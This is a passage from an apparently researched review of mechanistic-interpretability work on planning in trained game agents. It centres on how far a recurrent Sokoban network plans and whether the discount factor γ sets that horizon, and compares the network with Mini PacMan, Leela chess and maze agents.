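| Zig-zag | Solved up to 15×15, failed from 16×16 | Solved up to 25×25 |
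| Backtracking level | Solved at 20×20, failed at 30×30 and 40×40 | Solved up to 40×40 |

In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the original network failed on zig-zag levels of 16×16 and above no matter how many thinking steps they gave it, so a lack of time did not cause these failures.

Nobody retrained the network for these tests, and γ stayed the same. The trained network already had the rule for extending a route, and slightly larger weights let the rule work over a longer distance. With these weights, the agent was about halfway through the 40×40 level at step 100, so the whole solution takes far more steps than the 120-step maximum of a training episode. The discount may have influenced how strong the kernels became during training, but it doesn't limit the network afterwards.

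The 15×15 result is compatible with planned routes much longer than 15 squares, because 15 is the length of the board's side and a route can zig-zag through several alleys of nearly that length. The network can complete a long route in two ways despite the fading. Pieces growing from both ends can meet in the middle, which roughly doubles the distance they can cover. The agent can also start with an incomplete route and extend it as the box advances, which is safe in an alley where no wrong move looks attractive. The failure at 16×16 may come from a single alley becoming too long to bridge, but this is a guess.

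The network's normal read-out works only on 10×10 boards, so for larger boards the team replaced it with a small linear one that picks the next move from the third layer. The replacement was correct about 78% of the time on medium levels, so it could have caused some of the failures on large boards. But with the same type of read-out and stronger kernels, the agent solved levels it had failed before, so weak activation was probably the main problem on those levels.

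Human-made levels are a less controlled test. With the new read-out, the network solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) that fit within 10×10, 38 of 203 (19%) with one side longer than 10, and 64 of 484 (13%) with both sides longer. Fading explains only part of this decline, because larger levels can also have more boxes and harder puzzles. Even so, the largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area of a training board.

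### Why stronger weights eventually fail

The recurrent kernels also keep a finished route in place. An LSTM has a separate memory called the cell state, which in many networks stores information over long periods. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, which contains the path channels, the network could not solve any level. A route therefore lasts mainly because the network rewrites it from the hidden state at every tick.

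The kernels therefore have to be strong enough that distant arrows don't fade, but not so strong that a wrong route keeps renewing itself and the negative values from a wall can't erase it. With the kernels multiplied by 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, while the activations on other squares changed rapidly and at random. At 1.2, plans still faded on much larger levels. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

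### How 10 to 15 squares fits with 50 steps

A probe can read the agent's pushes about 50 steps ahead, although the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. This is probably because the squares are counted along one box's route, whereas the steps also include pushing the other boxes and walking between them. Four routes of 12 squares contain 48 pushes, not counting the walking. A network that could never extend a route past 12 squares could therefore still store a push more than 50 steps away.

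This reconciliation is inferred from the mechanism, and no published experiment tests it directly, but several findings support it. The network stores a direction at each square but apparently not the time of the push. It extends the routes of several boxes in parallel, and its long-term channels keep later moves out of the competition between directions. Ordinary Boxoban levels also rarely need a route long enough to fade, so the 50-step measurement was unlikely to reveal the limit.

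One could test the inference by measuring how a probe's accuracy varies with both the number of steps until a push and the number of squares between that push and the nearer end of the box's route. If the inference is right, accuracy should fall as the number of squares grows, even among pushes the same number of steps away. Among pushes the same number of squares away, accuracy should depend much less on the number of steps. Adding boxes to a board of the same size would help separate the two effects, because it increases the number of steps without making each route longer.

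### Is this search?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define a network as searching only if it evaluates several plans and picks the best. They saw the plan for one box change from one route to another, but found no sign of two plans at the same time. A probe trained to read the value of each plan also failed.

Their later work supplies part of what was missing. In the level with two equal routes, both are present at tick 2, and suppression between directions selects one. It is still unclear whether the network evaluates the routes. *Interpreting learned search* describes the strength of the path channels as analogous to a value function (an estimate of how good a plan is), because positive and negative values spread along a route and determine which route remains. The slides call it "sort of a value function".

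But an arrow's strength depends largely on whether the route grew in a straight line, has reached a target, or hit a wall. The strength doesn't include the penalty for each step, and under some conditions a longer route beats a shorter one. In the level with two equal routes, "down" also won at tick 6, while the routes were still growing, which suggests that the network wasn't comparing two finished plans. No one has found an explicit comparison of complete plans.

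DRC(3,3) also has no single representation of a future board and treats each box separately. A classical search algorithm, by contrast, simulates a move, updates the whole board, and continues from there.

Bush and colleagues use a looser standard for planning, which requires an agent to evaluate its plans and act on them but not to pick the best of several. They call the process "parallelized bidirectional search" because they saw routes grow forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several places at once. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from other examples, in which it replaced a blocked route with a longer one or changed which box it would push to which target. The work on kernels confirms that routes grow from both ends. It also shows that a wall is enough to erase a blocked route, so the network can drop the route without comparing it to anything.

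In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had teams of AI research agents study the same question without access to the original findings. The teams recovered about 8 of the 11 findings on average, but they missed that routes grow from both ends. Their miss is little reason to doubt that finding, because the teams also struggled with other findings about how plans form and with editing the network, and the kernels provide more direct evidence.

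*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier project at the same organisation, FAR AI, describes a network that finds a route by elimination alone. It starts at the dead ends of a maze and fills them in until only the path between two points is left. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer", but one with a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network's method is partly similar, but more flexible because it also builds routes that compete with each other.

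The evidence for search is incomplete by the 2024 definition, but the network does plan by the looser standard, because it predicts where a route will fail and changes the route. Taufeeque and colleagues have become more cautious in their wording. The earlier version of their paper compares the mechanisms to "classic bidirectional search", while the published abstract describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". The slides go further and present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. This fits the researchers' definition of an optimizer only if the competition between activations counts as picking the best plan.

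Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only part of one trained network. They are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban work the same way, but they can't prove it, and they warn that other architectures or games might lead to a different algorithm. They couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, some of which seem to matter on harder levels. The extension kernels also look much tidier when averaged than they do individually, and most of those that link box-down channels to each other don't show the ideal pattern.

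Some of the agent's choices remain unexplained too. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it chooses. The agent also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers know how the network builds each route, but they can't yet explain when the agent switches boxes or how the network decides the order in which to carry out the routes.

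## Does the training discount set the measured horizon?

γ could set how far DRC(3,3) plans only by shaping the network's weights during training. Training the same network at several discount factors and comparing the plans would test this directly, but no published study appears to have done so. Bush and colleagues left the role of training factors in emergent planning to future work. The existing measurements can still test parts of the three predictions.

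### Fifty steps against 33

The box probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained was still right about most pushes at 50 steps. The decoded horizon therefore has no hard limit at the roughly 33-step discount horizon set by γ.

A cap on planning at some multiple of the discount horizon is harder to rule out. At γ = 0.97, giving up an immediate point for the reward for finishing a level is worthwhile if that reward is at most about 76 steps away. Most Boxoban levels end long before that, and a probe can't decode a push that never happens, so probing on these levels can't detect a cap at 76 steps.

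The unit of distance also matters. The plan reaches past the discount horizon when distance is counted in steps, but it fades after 10 to 15 squares along one box's route, so it would never have reached a limit of 33 squares on a single route. The 50-step result rules out a cap on how early the network can store a push, but not a cap on how many pushes it can link together.

No one has clearly shown a behavioural horizon beyond 33 steps either. In the longest corridor levels, the agent walks 14 steps in and 14 steps back, so the finishing reward is a little over 30 steps away. An agent that avoids the trap there may be responding to that reward, or only to the point it would earn sooner for the far box.

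Another task shows that an agent trained at γ = 0.97 can learn to pursue rewards more than 33 steps away. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) to cross a 32×32 grid with obstacles, using the settings they had tuned on Sokoban. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and touching an obstacle lost 1. After ten million steps of training, the agent solved 99% of the grids. By this reference's own count, about 14% of random pairs of start and goal squares on such a grid are more than 33 steps apart even without obstacles, so the agent must have reached most of the distant goals. Heading roughly towards the goal and steering around each obstacle would often be enough, so the agent didn't need a 33-step plan.

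### One discount factor, several horizons

γ alone does not seem to determine how far a network plans. DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and the ResNet were all trained at γ = 0.97, yet probes decoded their pushes different distances ahead. The test levels also differed, but DRC(1,1) did worse than DRC(3,3) even though its levels were easier.

The length of the plan also changes within a single network, with no change to γ. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues counted the squares where the box probe predicted a push. The count grew by 2.03 squares per step while the agent walked in a cycle, and by 1.37 squares at comparable steps outside cycles. The ResNet has no memory, and its plan did not improve from one step to the next. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 also lengthened the routes.

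The levels used for training probably matter too. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1) on medium levels, and it solved 80% of the hard levels. Taufeeque's team trained a DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels, and it solved 42.8% of the hard levels. Both used γ = 0.97. The networks also differ in architecture, so the training levels may not explain the whole gap, but it shows how much performance on hard levels can vary at the same discount factor.

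The measured horizon varied in these comparisons while γ stayed fixed, so γ is not the only cause. But without varying γ, the comparisons can't rule out that it has an effect. Architecture, thinking time and training levels might all move the horizon around a value that γ helps to set.

The shape of the probe's accuracy curve also does little to show whether γ weights the plan gradually or only has to exceed a threshold. If the weighting is gradual, the probe should be less accurate for distant pushes than for near ones. But distant pushes are harder to predict in any agent that sometimes changes its plan, whatever its discount factor. A gentle decline up to 50 steps therefore fits both gradual weighting and a threshold that γ = 0.97 already exceeds.

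### What the stored plan leaves out

The path channels offer a more direct test. If an arrow's strength measured discounted reward, arrows on longer routes would be weaker, because each extra step delays the reward and adds a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations don't appear to follow either the discount or the step penalty.

On large boards, a route's signal weakens with each further square, but much too steeply for γ itself to be the cause. If each square passed on 97% of its activation, a route would keep 63% of its strength after 15 squares and 40% after 30, yet the network's routes fail at 10 to 15 squares. The size of the training boards is a better explanation.

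The test in which the network chose a 13-square path over a 7-square one shows that activation strength decides between routes. When both paths were two squares short of the target, the straight extension kernels carried the longer path across the gap with stronger activation, and the longer path suppressed the shorter one.

Under the training reward, the longer path is clearly worse. If this is the last box, placing it earns 11 points in total. Counting only the pushes, with γ = 0.97 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, the 7-square path has a discounted return of about 8.5 points and the 13-square path about 6.5. A network that compared discounted returns would choose the shorter path, even if the longer one had a stronger connection.

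In ordinary play the network usually chooses the shorter path. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this is because routes grow a few squares per tick, so a short one normally connects first and then suppresses the others. The network gets most of the benefit of preferring short routes without storing their length. Both the discount and the step penalty reward short solutions, so either could have favoured this arrangement during training.

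The test shows that connection strength can override length. But it used one handmade level and an artificial starting state, so it is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that the path channels don't capture plan length at all.

The network's value output is different, because training pushes it towards the discounted return. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to reproduce this output from the network's activations. Probes given the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer. Probes given only each channel's average over the board, which contains no information about position, still explained 95.2% to 99.5%. Those given only one square explained 41% to 79%. The team suggests that the probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on, and that the value output may do the same with the path channels. This is a conjecture, but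 it would explain why the averages are nearly as informative as the full board.

A count of remaining steps is enough to estimate the return if the agent is going to finish. Leaving out the points for individual boxes, a position n steps from the finish is worth

V(n) = 10γ^n − 0.1 × (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ)

| Steps to the finish | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.97 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
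| 10 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| 30 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 50 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 2.1 |

Three networks could store the same 30-step plan and give it these three different values if they differed only in the weights that turn the plan into a value. γ can therefore change the value the agent assigns to a plan without changing how far the plan extends. The probe results are consistent with this but don't prove it. The probe reproduced the network's estimate, which can differ from the return the agent actually gets.

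### How γ could still shape the plan

The value output and the choice of move share the same recurrent layers, so training the value output also changes the weights that build plans. To estimate the return accurately, the network has to distinguish long solutions from slightly longer ones, and γ determines how much their returns differ. By the formula above, lengthening a 50-step solution by one step lowers its value by about 0.09 points at γ = 0.97 but 0.006 at γ = 0.9. At the lower γ, training the value output therefore does very little to make the network represent the far end of a plan.

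γ might also affect the strength of the extension kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues examined copies of the network saved during training. After 19 million of the two billion steps, the short-term box channels already had their final pattern, in which each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others. The weights then went on growing while the pattern stayed the same. The basic structure appears very early, but its strength has a long time to adjust, and small changes in strength can greatly change how far a route extends. A higher γ gives more weight to failures on long levels, which could push the kernels to become stronger. On 8×8 boards the effect may be small, because few routes are long enough to fade at any γ.

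The only published remark on other discount factors in these agents comes from Guez and colleagues, who chose the lower γ for stability and saw slightly lower peak performance. This doesn't show that a higher γ makes the agents plan further, because the remark also covers the researchers' use of λ-returns, and agents can perform better for many other reasons.

A lower γ can give better results even when the designer cares about distant rewards. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate a model of their environment from limited data and then plan with it. They let each agent plan with a lower discount factor than γ_eval, the one used to judge its performance. In 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and with γ_eval = 0.99, planning with a lower γ often gave better results.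 The best γ rose as the agents got more data.

Their explanation is that a lower γ leaves fewer policies to choose from. The planner chooses from the set of policies that could be optimal in some environment with the same rewards. At γ = 0, barring ties, the set contains only the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and close to γ = 1 it includes nearly every policy. With ten states and two actions, it then includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with little data can easily pick a policy from this larger set that looks good only because of errors in its model.

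The paper also bounds the resulting loss. If R_max is the largest reward, n the number of samples for each action in each state, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ R_max × [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2R_max/(1−γ)² × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the difference between the two discount horizons, which is 67 for γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.97. The second term is the loss from errors in the model. It grows at least with the square of the planning horizon, and it shrinks as data accumulates.

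The Sokoban agents' setting is very different. They have no separately estimated model, and they train for hundreds of millions or billions of steps on 900,000 levels, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be a strong reason to use a low γ.

A closer match to their training comes from Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects each value estimate using the next one, much as the Sokoban agents do when they bootstrap. For several such methods, they showed that lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, a penalty that discourages the learner from fitting noise. A line of algebra gives the intuition. With V(s′) as the estimated value of the next position, the target for an update is

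r + γV(s′) = r + γ_eval V(s′) − (γ_eval − γ)V(s′)

Using a discount of 0.97 instead of 0.99 subtracts 2% of the next estimate at every update, which pulls the estimates towards zero. In the experiments, how well this worked depended strongly on the data, including its amount and distribution.

A high γ can also help or hurt depending on the learning algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm while it ran. A conventional discount factor consistently reduced performance when run lengths differed greatly. Removing the discount (γ = 1) solved the problem for a method that learns action values, but not for PPO, an actor-critic method, because the variance was too high.

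The Sokoban agents also use an actor-critic method, so they could have the same difficulty. If every step added independent noise of the same size to the reward, the return over 120 steps would have 2.7 times as much variance at γ = 0.99 as at 0.97, and 6.3 times as much at 0.999. Bootstrapping after 20 steps reduces this noise, but it relies on value estimates that may be wrong.

So γ can change what an agent learns, even when the best policy stays the same. These studies make it plausible that γ also affects the agent's plan, but they don't show that it does, because none of them measured a plan inside a network.

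### Level length as a rival explanation

The median solution on the unfiltered training levels is 30 steps, close to the discount horizon of 33. If researchers found a plan that reached about 30 steps, they couldn't tell whether the discount or the levels had set its length. Likewise, a decoded horizon of 50 steps may only mean that few levels have pushes more than 50 steps away.

The two explanations are hard to separate because changing γ can have the same effect as changing the pace of the task. Jiang and colleagues use this to prove that the set of possible optimal policies grows with γ. In their construction, if any environment is slowed down so that each action has no effect about two times in three, an agent with γ = 0.99 ranks all policies in the slow environment exactly as an agent with γ = 0.97 ranks them in the original. The discount horizon is three times as long, but the task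 also takes three times as long. The agent's ranking of policies therefore depends on the discount horizon relative to the length of the task.

The same γ can also matter more in one task than in another of equal length. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies task features that limit the loss from a short horizon when the planner has an accurate model. Some depend only on the rewards and others only on how actions change the state. In Sokoban, for example, a level where every mistake shows up within a few steps should be much less sensitive to γ than one with a long corridor and a tempting target at its entrance.

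### Training at four discount factors

An experiment could separate the effect of γ from that of level length by training DRC(3,3) at γ = 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999, with separate runs on short and long levels at each value. Taufeeque and colleagues have published optimal solutions for Boxoban levels, which would make it easy to sort the levels by length.

Solutions of at most 20 steps would suit the short set. The break-even point for a greedy push is about 22 steps at γ = 0.9, so waiting for the finishing reward is the better choice at all four discount factors. Solutions of 50 to 70 steps would suit the long set. Measured from the start of these solutions, the greedy push has a higher discounted return than waiting at γ = 0.9, but not at the other three values.

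With three random starting points for each combination, the experiment needs 24 networks. Training each for 800 million steps takes about 19 billion steps in total, ten times as many as the original DRC(3,3) was trained for.

With λ = 0.97, as in the work of Guez and colleagues, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 would also stretch the λ-return's window from about 8 steps to 32. With λ = 0.5, the window would stay at about 2 steps, so the experiment would come closer to varying γ alone. The 120-step time limit also makes the two highest discount factors differ less than their nominal horizons suggest. At γ = 0.999, the reward weights add up to 113 over 120 steps, compared with a nominal horizon of 1,000.

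The researchers should test all the networks on the same new levels, some short and some long, and take three measurements:

- For the decoded horizon, they would train fresh probes for each network and compare them at each distance with a predictor that sees only the board.
- To count greedy errors, they would use a solver to find pushes that place a box on a target but make the level unsolvable. On long levels at γ = 0.9, such a push may be the right choice by the agent's own training objective, so it should count separately.
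- For pausing, they would count cycles in the first five steps, and then repeat the test with the same number of forced thinking steps for every network.

The predictions differ most on the long test levels:

| If this is true | Decoded horizon | Greedy errors | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ caps the plan | Drops sharply at a fixed multiple of 1/(1−γ), for example 15 to 22 steps at γ = 0.9 | Common when the consequence lies beyond the drop | Increases with γ, because longer plans take more ticks |
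| γ weights the plan gradually | Has no sharp edge; distant readings improve steadily as γ rises | Become steadily rarer as γ rises | Increases steadily with γ |
| γ stops mattering above a threshold | About the same from 0.97 upwards, perhaps shorter at 0.9 | Common at 0.9, rare from 0.97 upwards | May still increase above 0.97 |
| Level length sets the plan | Longer after training on long levels, at every γ | Rarer after training on long levels, at every γ | Depends more on the training levels than on γ |

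The range of 15 to 22 steps at γ = 0.9 is scaled down from what is known at γ = 0.97. At γ = 0.97, the plan reaches at least 50 steps, or 1.5 discount horizons, which corresponds to 15 steps at γ = 0.9. Scaling down the break-even point gives 22 steps.

Pausing is the least useful measurement for choosing between the predictions. At a higher γ, a pause is worthwhile for a smaller relative rise in the chance of solving the level, so agents may pause more even if the plan stays the same. Measuring it is still necessary to find out whether agents with a higher γ look further ahead only because they take more time.

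This lower threshold may have little influence. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained DRC(3,3) with a "do nothing" action whose penalty ranged from 0.05 to 0.1, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. As the idle penalty fell, the agents replaced more of their walking in circles with standing still, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles, including idle steps, stayed about the same or fell slightly. A smaller idle penalty also lowers the rise needed to justify a pause, so the total should have risen if the agents responded to that threshold. This result isn't conclusive, because changing γ has other effects, but it makes a large increase in pausing less likely.

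Differences in skill could confound the comparison. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 may solve fewer levels, and a weak agent that keeps changing its plans is harder to predict. Besides the finished networks, the researchers could compare saved copies that solve the same share of levels. If the plans differed only between the finished networks, γ might be affecting general skill rather than the plan in particular.

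A team with less computing power could start with γ = 0.9 and 0.97 on the long levels. A reward 50 steps away keeps 22% of its weight at 0.97 but only 0.5% at 0.9. If a probe decoded pushes 50 steps ahead equally well from both networks, that would rule out a cap tied to the discount horizon and make gradual weighting hard to defend. If the probe did much worse on the 0.9 network, the team would need to test values in between, such as 0.93 and 0.95, to distinguish a steady decline from a threshold.

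Taking a network already trained at γ = 0.97 and continuing its training at 0.9 would require even less compute. The agent might start taking greedy points while its path channels still extended routes as far as before. γ would then be affecting how the agent uses its plan but not how far the plan reaches.

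## Do other trained agents show the same pattern?

No one has compared the plans of Sokoban networks trained at different discount factors, but networks for other games allow two partial comparisons. Bush and colleagues trained the same architecture at the same γ on a different game. The network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero learned from game results with no discount. A maze agent that can choose to stop and think also provides some evidence, though more about pausing than about the length of plans.

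### The same network in Mini PacMan

In Mini PacMan, the agent walks through a maze eating food while ghosts chase it. Each piece of food is worth 1 point, and each of the maze's four power pills is worth 2. After the agent eats a pill, the ghosts flee, and for the next 20 turns the agent can eat them for 5 points each. When all the food is gone, the maze refills and new ghosts appear. The game ends when a ghost catches the agent or the agent spends 500 steps on one level without finishing it.

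Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on random 13×13 mazes for 250 million steps, using the same training scheme as for Sokoban, including γ = 0.97. This agent is the closest comparison available because it is model-free and recurrent and has the same discount horizon of 33 steps.

They first tried a probe that had worked in Sokoban. For each square, it predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square, however far in the future. They found little sign that the network represents this. After some experimentation, they found that probes could read the agent's path if the labels covered only the next 16 steps. A probe that saw a single square's activations could predict whether the agent would visit that square within 16 steps. Probes that also predicted the direction worked much better when they saw a 3×3 patch. The network may therefore store only whether the agent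 will visit a square, or it may spread the direction over neighbouring squares.

The researchers chose the 16-step window, so it is not a measured limit on how far the network plans. They don't report results for windows of 8 or 32 steps, or the accuracy at each distance within the 16. A network that planned only its next ten moves could still do fairly well on this test.

The first probe's failure doesn't show a limit on how far the agent plans either. In Sokoban, the agent never returns to many of the squares, and the episode ends once it solves the puzzle. In Mini PacMan, the agent has to cross every open square to clear a level and then do it again in the next one. The first probe therefore had to predict a visit to nearly every open square, including visits after new ghosts had appeared, so it could score badly even if the network had an excellent 40-step plan.

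The decoded paths were usually connected and often led to a pill or an edible ghost. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent has no fixed planning horizon in this game, whereas in Sokoban it seems to plan to the end of the episode. If a plan ends at the next attractive target, its length varies with the maze, so no fixed window will match it well. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the fairly low probe scores. The agent also changed large parts of its plan during play and seemed to consider several plans at once.

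The discount is unlikely to end these plans. At γ = 0.97, a reward 16 steps away keeps 61% of its weight, and a ghost 20 steps away is still worth 2.7 points, compared with 1 point for food eaten immediately. But the agent can no longer eat the ghosts after 20 turns, so a longer plan to catch one would be no use, whatever the value of γ.

The comparison suggests that the same network at the same discount forms plans of different lengths in different games. The evidence is limited to one agent and a few drawn episodes, and the researchers call the results "very preliminary". They also report no edits to test whether the decoded path drives the agent's moves.

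### Chess without a discount

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with the search switched off. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and it turns a chess position into a probability for each legal move in a single pass. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads copy information between them.

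This network is much less like the Sokoban agent. It isn't recurrent, so it carries nothing over from one move to the next and gains nothing from seeing the same position twice. It also learned from the output of a search algorithm rather than by trial and error.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how a Leela network is trained on games it plays against itself, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose each move. The search explores promising lines of play and counts how often it tries each move. Training then pushes the network's move probabilities towards these counts, and its estimate of who will win towards the final result of the game. The network therefore learns from examples produced by a planner, although it has no planner built into it.

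Neither target includes a discount, so a win counts the same whether it comes in 10 moves or 100. This corresponds to γ = 1 and an infinite discount horizon. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two targets for a more recent Leela network.

Some related networks had an extra training target that favours the near future. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, also trained their networks to predict a moving average of future rewards with an expected depth of 6, which works much like a discount. They added this target to speed up training and kept the plain game result as a main target. Sandmann and colleagues mention only the two undiscounted targets in their description of the network that Jenner's team studied.

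Jenner's team counts each player's turn as one move, which chess players call a half-move. The first is the move the network is about to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next move. The team started from puzzles on the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning line. It kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not.

A probe predicted the destination square of the third half-move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The 92% comes from difficult puzzles that the network solves, so it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

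Jenner and colleagues also tested whether this information affects the current move. They changed one detail of a position, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered board. Then they copied the activations of a single square from that run into a run on the original board. Copying the layer 10 activations of the third half-move's destination square had an average effect on the correct first move equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, they also found the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third half-moves. On average, that effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

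One attention head often carries information from the destination of the third half-move back to the destination of the first. When the team set the strength of that single link to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

These experiments come close to the missing Sokoban test of editing a single distant arrow. They are less clean because a square's activations can hold information besides the planned move, such as which pieces attack the square.

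Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Altering the destination of the fifth had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Altering that of the seventh had a small effect, and a probe predicted the seventh half-move only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh half-move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The current move counts as the first, so the seventh is six half-moves into the future, or three more moves by the same player. Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles of this length and didn't test longer ones, so he inferred the limit from the weaker signal at the seventh half-move.

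The effect also varied a lot at the same distance. For the fifth half-move, it was strong when the opponent's fourth landed on the same square as the player's third, as in a recapture, but barely visible when the player's fifth landed on the same square as the opponent's fourth. A single number of half-moves therefore describes the network's look-ahead poorly.

The attention head that links the third half-move to the first also carries information back from the fifth and seventh. Cruz found that the head responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur early or late in the line. The network seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances, much as the Sokoban network uses the same kernels to extend a route at every square.

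Training didn't discount the game result, so a discount can't explain why this look-ahead is so short. The number of layers is a more likely limit. The network has to work out the later moves and bring the result back to the first one in a single pass, and in Jenner's experiments the most important information had mostly moved to the first move's square after layer 12. The training targets may matter too, since following a line further than the search did would do little to help the network match them. No one has tested these explanations against each other. The chess results show that look-ahead can be short without a discount, but a discount may still affect agents trained with one.

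#### When the move doesn't match the look-ahead

A network can look far enough ahead and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move the same chess network favoured after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. When they repeated the Jenner team's tests on these puzzles, the network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and those representations still affected the probability of the correct first move.

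Most of the errors were overly cautious moves. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When the researchers steered the network away from its bias toward safe play, it solved 72% of the puzzles. They conclude that this bias overrides a solution the network has already computed.

So in Sokoban, the network may have foreseen the consequence of a greedy push and made it anyway. Counting such errors could therefore underestimate how far the network looks ahead.

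Good play over many moves can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a network seem to plan further ahead than it does. Monroe and Chalmers report that their largest network finds every move of Nigel Short's famous king march across the board against Jan Timman, and they present this as an example of long-term planning. But the network is given the new position before each move, so it could find each step of the march without having foreseen the next.

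### An agent that learns when to think

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that can think as a separate action. It moves through a 4×4 maze whose opposite edges connect. The agent first has to find a hidden goal, then restarts from random squares and returns to the goal as often as it can within 20 simulated seconds.

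The agent is a recurrent network with 100 units. Jensen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning for 8 million episodes to maximise its total reward per episode. Their stated objective has no discount, although the fixed episode length makes time valuable.

At each point the agent can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or run a "rollout", which takes 120. In a rollout, the network samples a series of actions from its own policy without taking them, and a learned model predicts where each would lead. The rollout ends when the predicted path reaches the goal or after eight actions. The network then receives the sampled actions as an extra input, along with whether the path reached the goal.

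The researchers chose the limit of eight, so it isn't evidence of how far a network learns to plan. The limit is also high for such a small maze, where any two squares would be at most four steps apart without walls. And the agent isn't model-free, because the researchers trained it to predict the results of its actions and supplied the procedure for rollouts, leaving it to learn when to use them.

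A rollout takes 30% as long as a move, so it is worthwhile if it shortens the route to the goal by more than 0.3 moves on average, ignoring the end of the episode. The trained agents chose a rollout in about 30% of their decisions. By this reference's calculation, those rollouts take up 11% of the episode and leave time for about 44 moves instead of 50.

The agents ran more rollouts when they were far from the goal and just after they had restarted from a new square. The 94 people who played the same game also thought for longer in these situations. Similarly, longer routes in the Sokoban corridors required more thinking steps.

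Thinking takes the Sokoban agent more time than it takes the maze agent, because each pause uses whole steps. The maze agent learned to think at useful moments without a discount, but it had a dedicated thinking action that took little time. We therefore can't infer from the comparison whether a higher γ would make the Sokoban agent pause more, or at better moments.

### Comparing the distances

| Task and network | Discount in training | Distance reported | Method |
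|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, DRC(3,3) | γ = 0.97 | About 50 steps, for box pushes | Probe accuracy at each distance |
| Mini PacMan, DRC(3,3) | γ = 0.97 | Some moves within 16 steps; no limit measured | Probe with a window chosen by the researchers |
| Chess, Leela's network without search | None on the game result | Third half-move clearly, seventh weakly | Probes, and changes to activations that alter the current move |
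| 4×4 maze, recurrent agent with a learned model | None in the stated objective | At most 8 imagined moves | Limit set by the designers |

A Sokoban step and a chess half-move aren't equivalent, so this table doesn't show that the Sokoban network looks seven times as far ahead as the chess network. One reason is that a chess player has more options. Monroe and Chalmers use 20 legal moves as a rough average, while a Sokoban agent can move in at most four directions. Six half-moves with 20 options each allow 64 million sequences, about as many as 13 Sokoban steps with four options each. But these counts don't give us a way to convert distances between the games, because many Sokoban sequences are just different routes to the same square, and most legal moves in a chess puzzle are plainly bad.

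The Sokoban and chess distances also measure different things. Many of the 50 steps before a Sokoban push may involve other boxes, whereas the seventh half-move in a chess puzzle usually makes sense only after the six before it. A closer Sokoban equivalent is the number of squares the network can link into one box's route, which is about 10 to 15 on large boards. That comparison is still imperfect, because extending a straight push by one square is much easier than predicting an opponent's reply.

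Sokoban and Mini PacMan are easier to compare, since both agents take single steps on a grid and have the same architecture and discount. But to find out whether the plans are shorter in Mini PacMan, researchers would have to measure the probe's accuracy at each distance in that game too.
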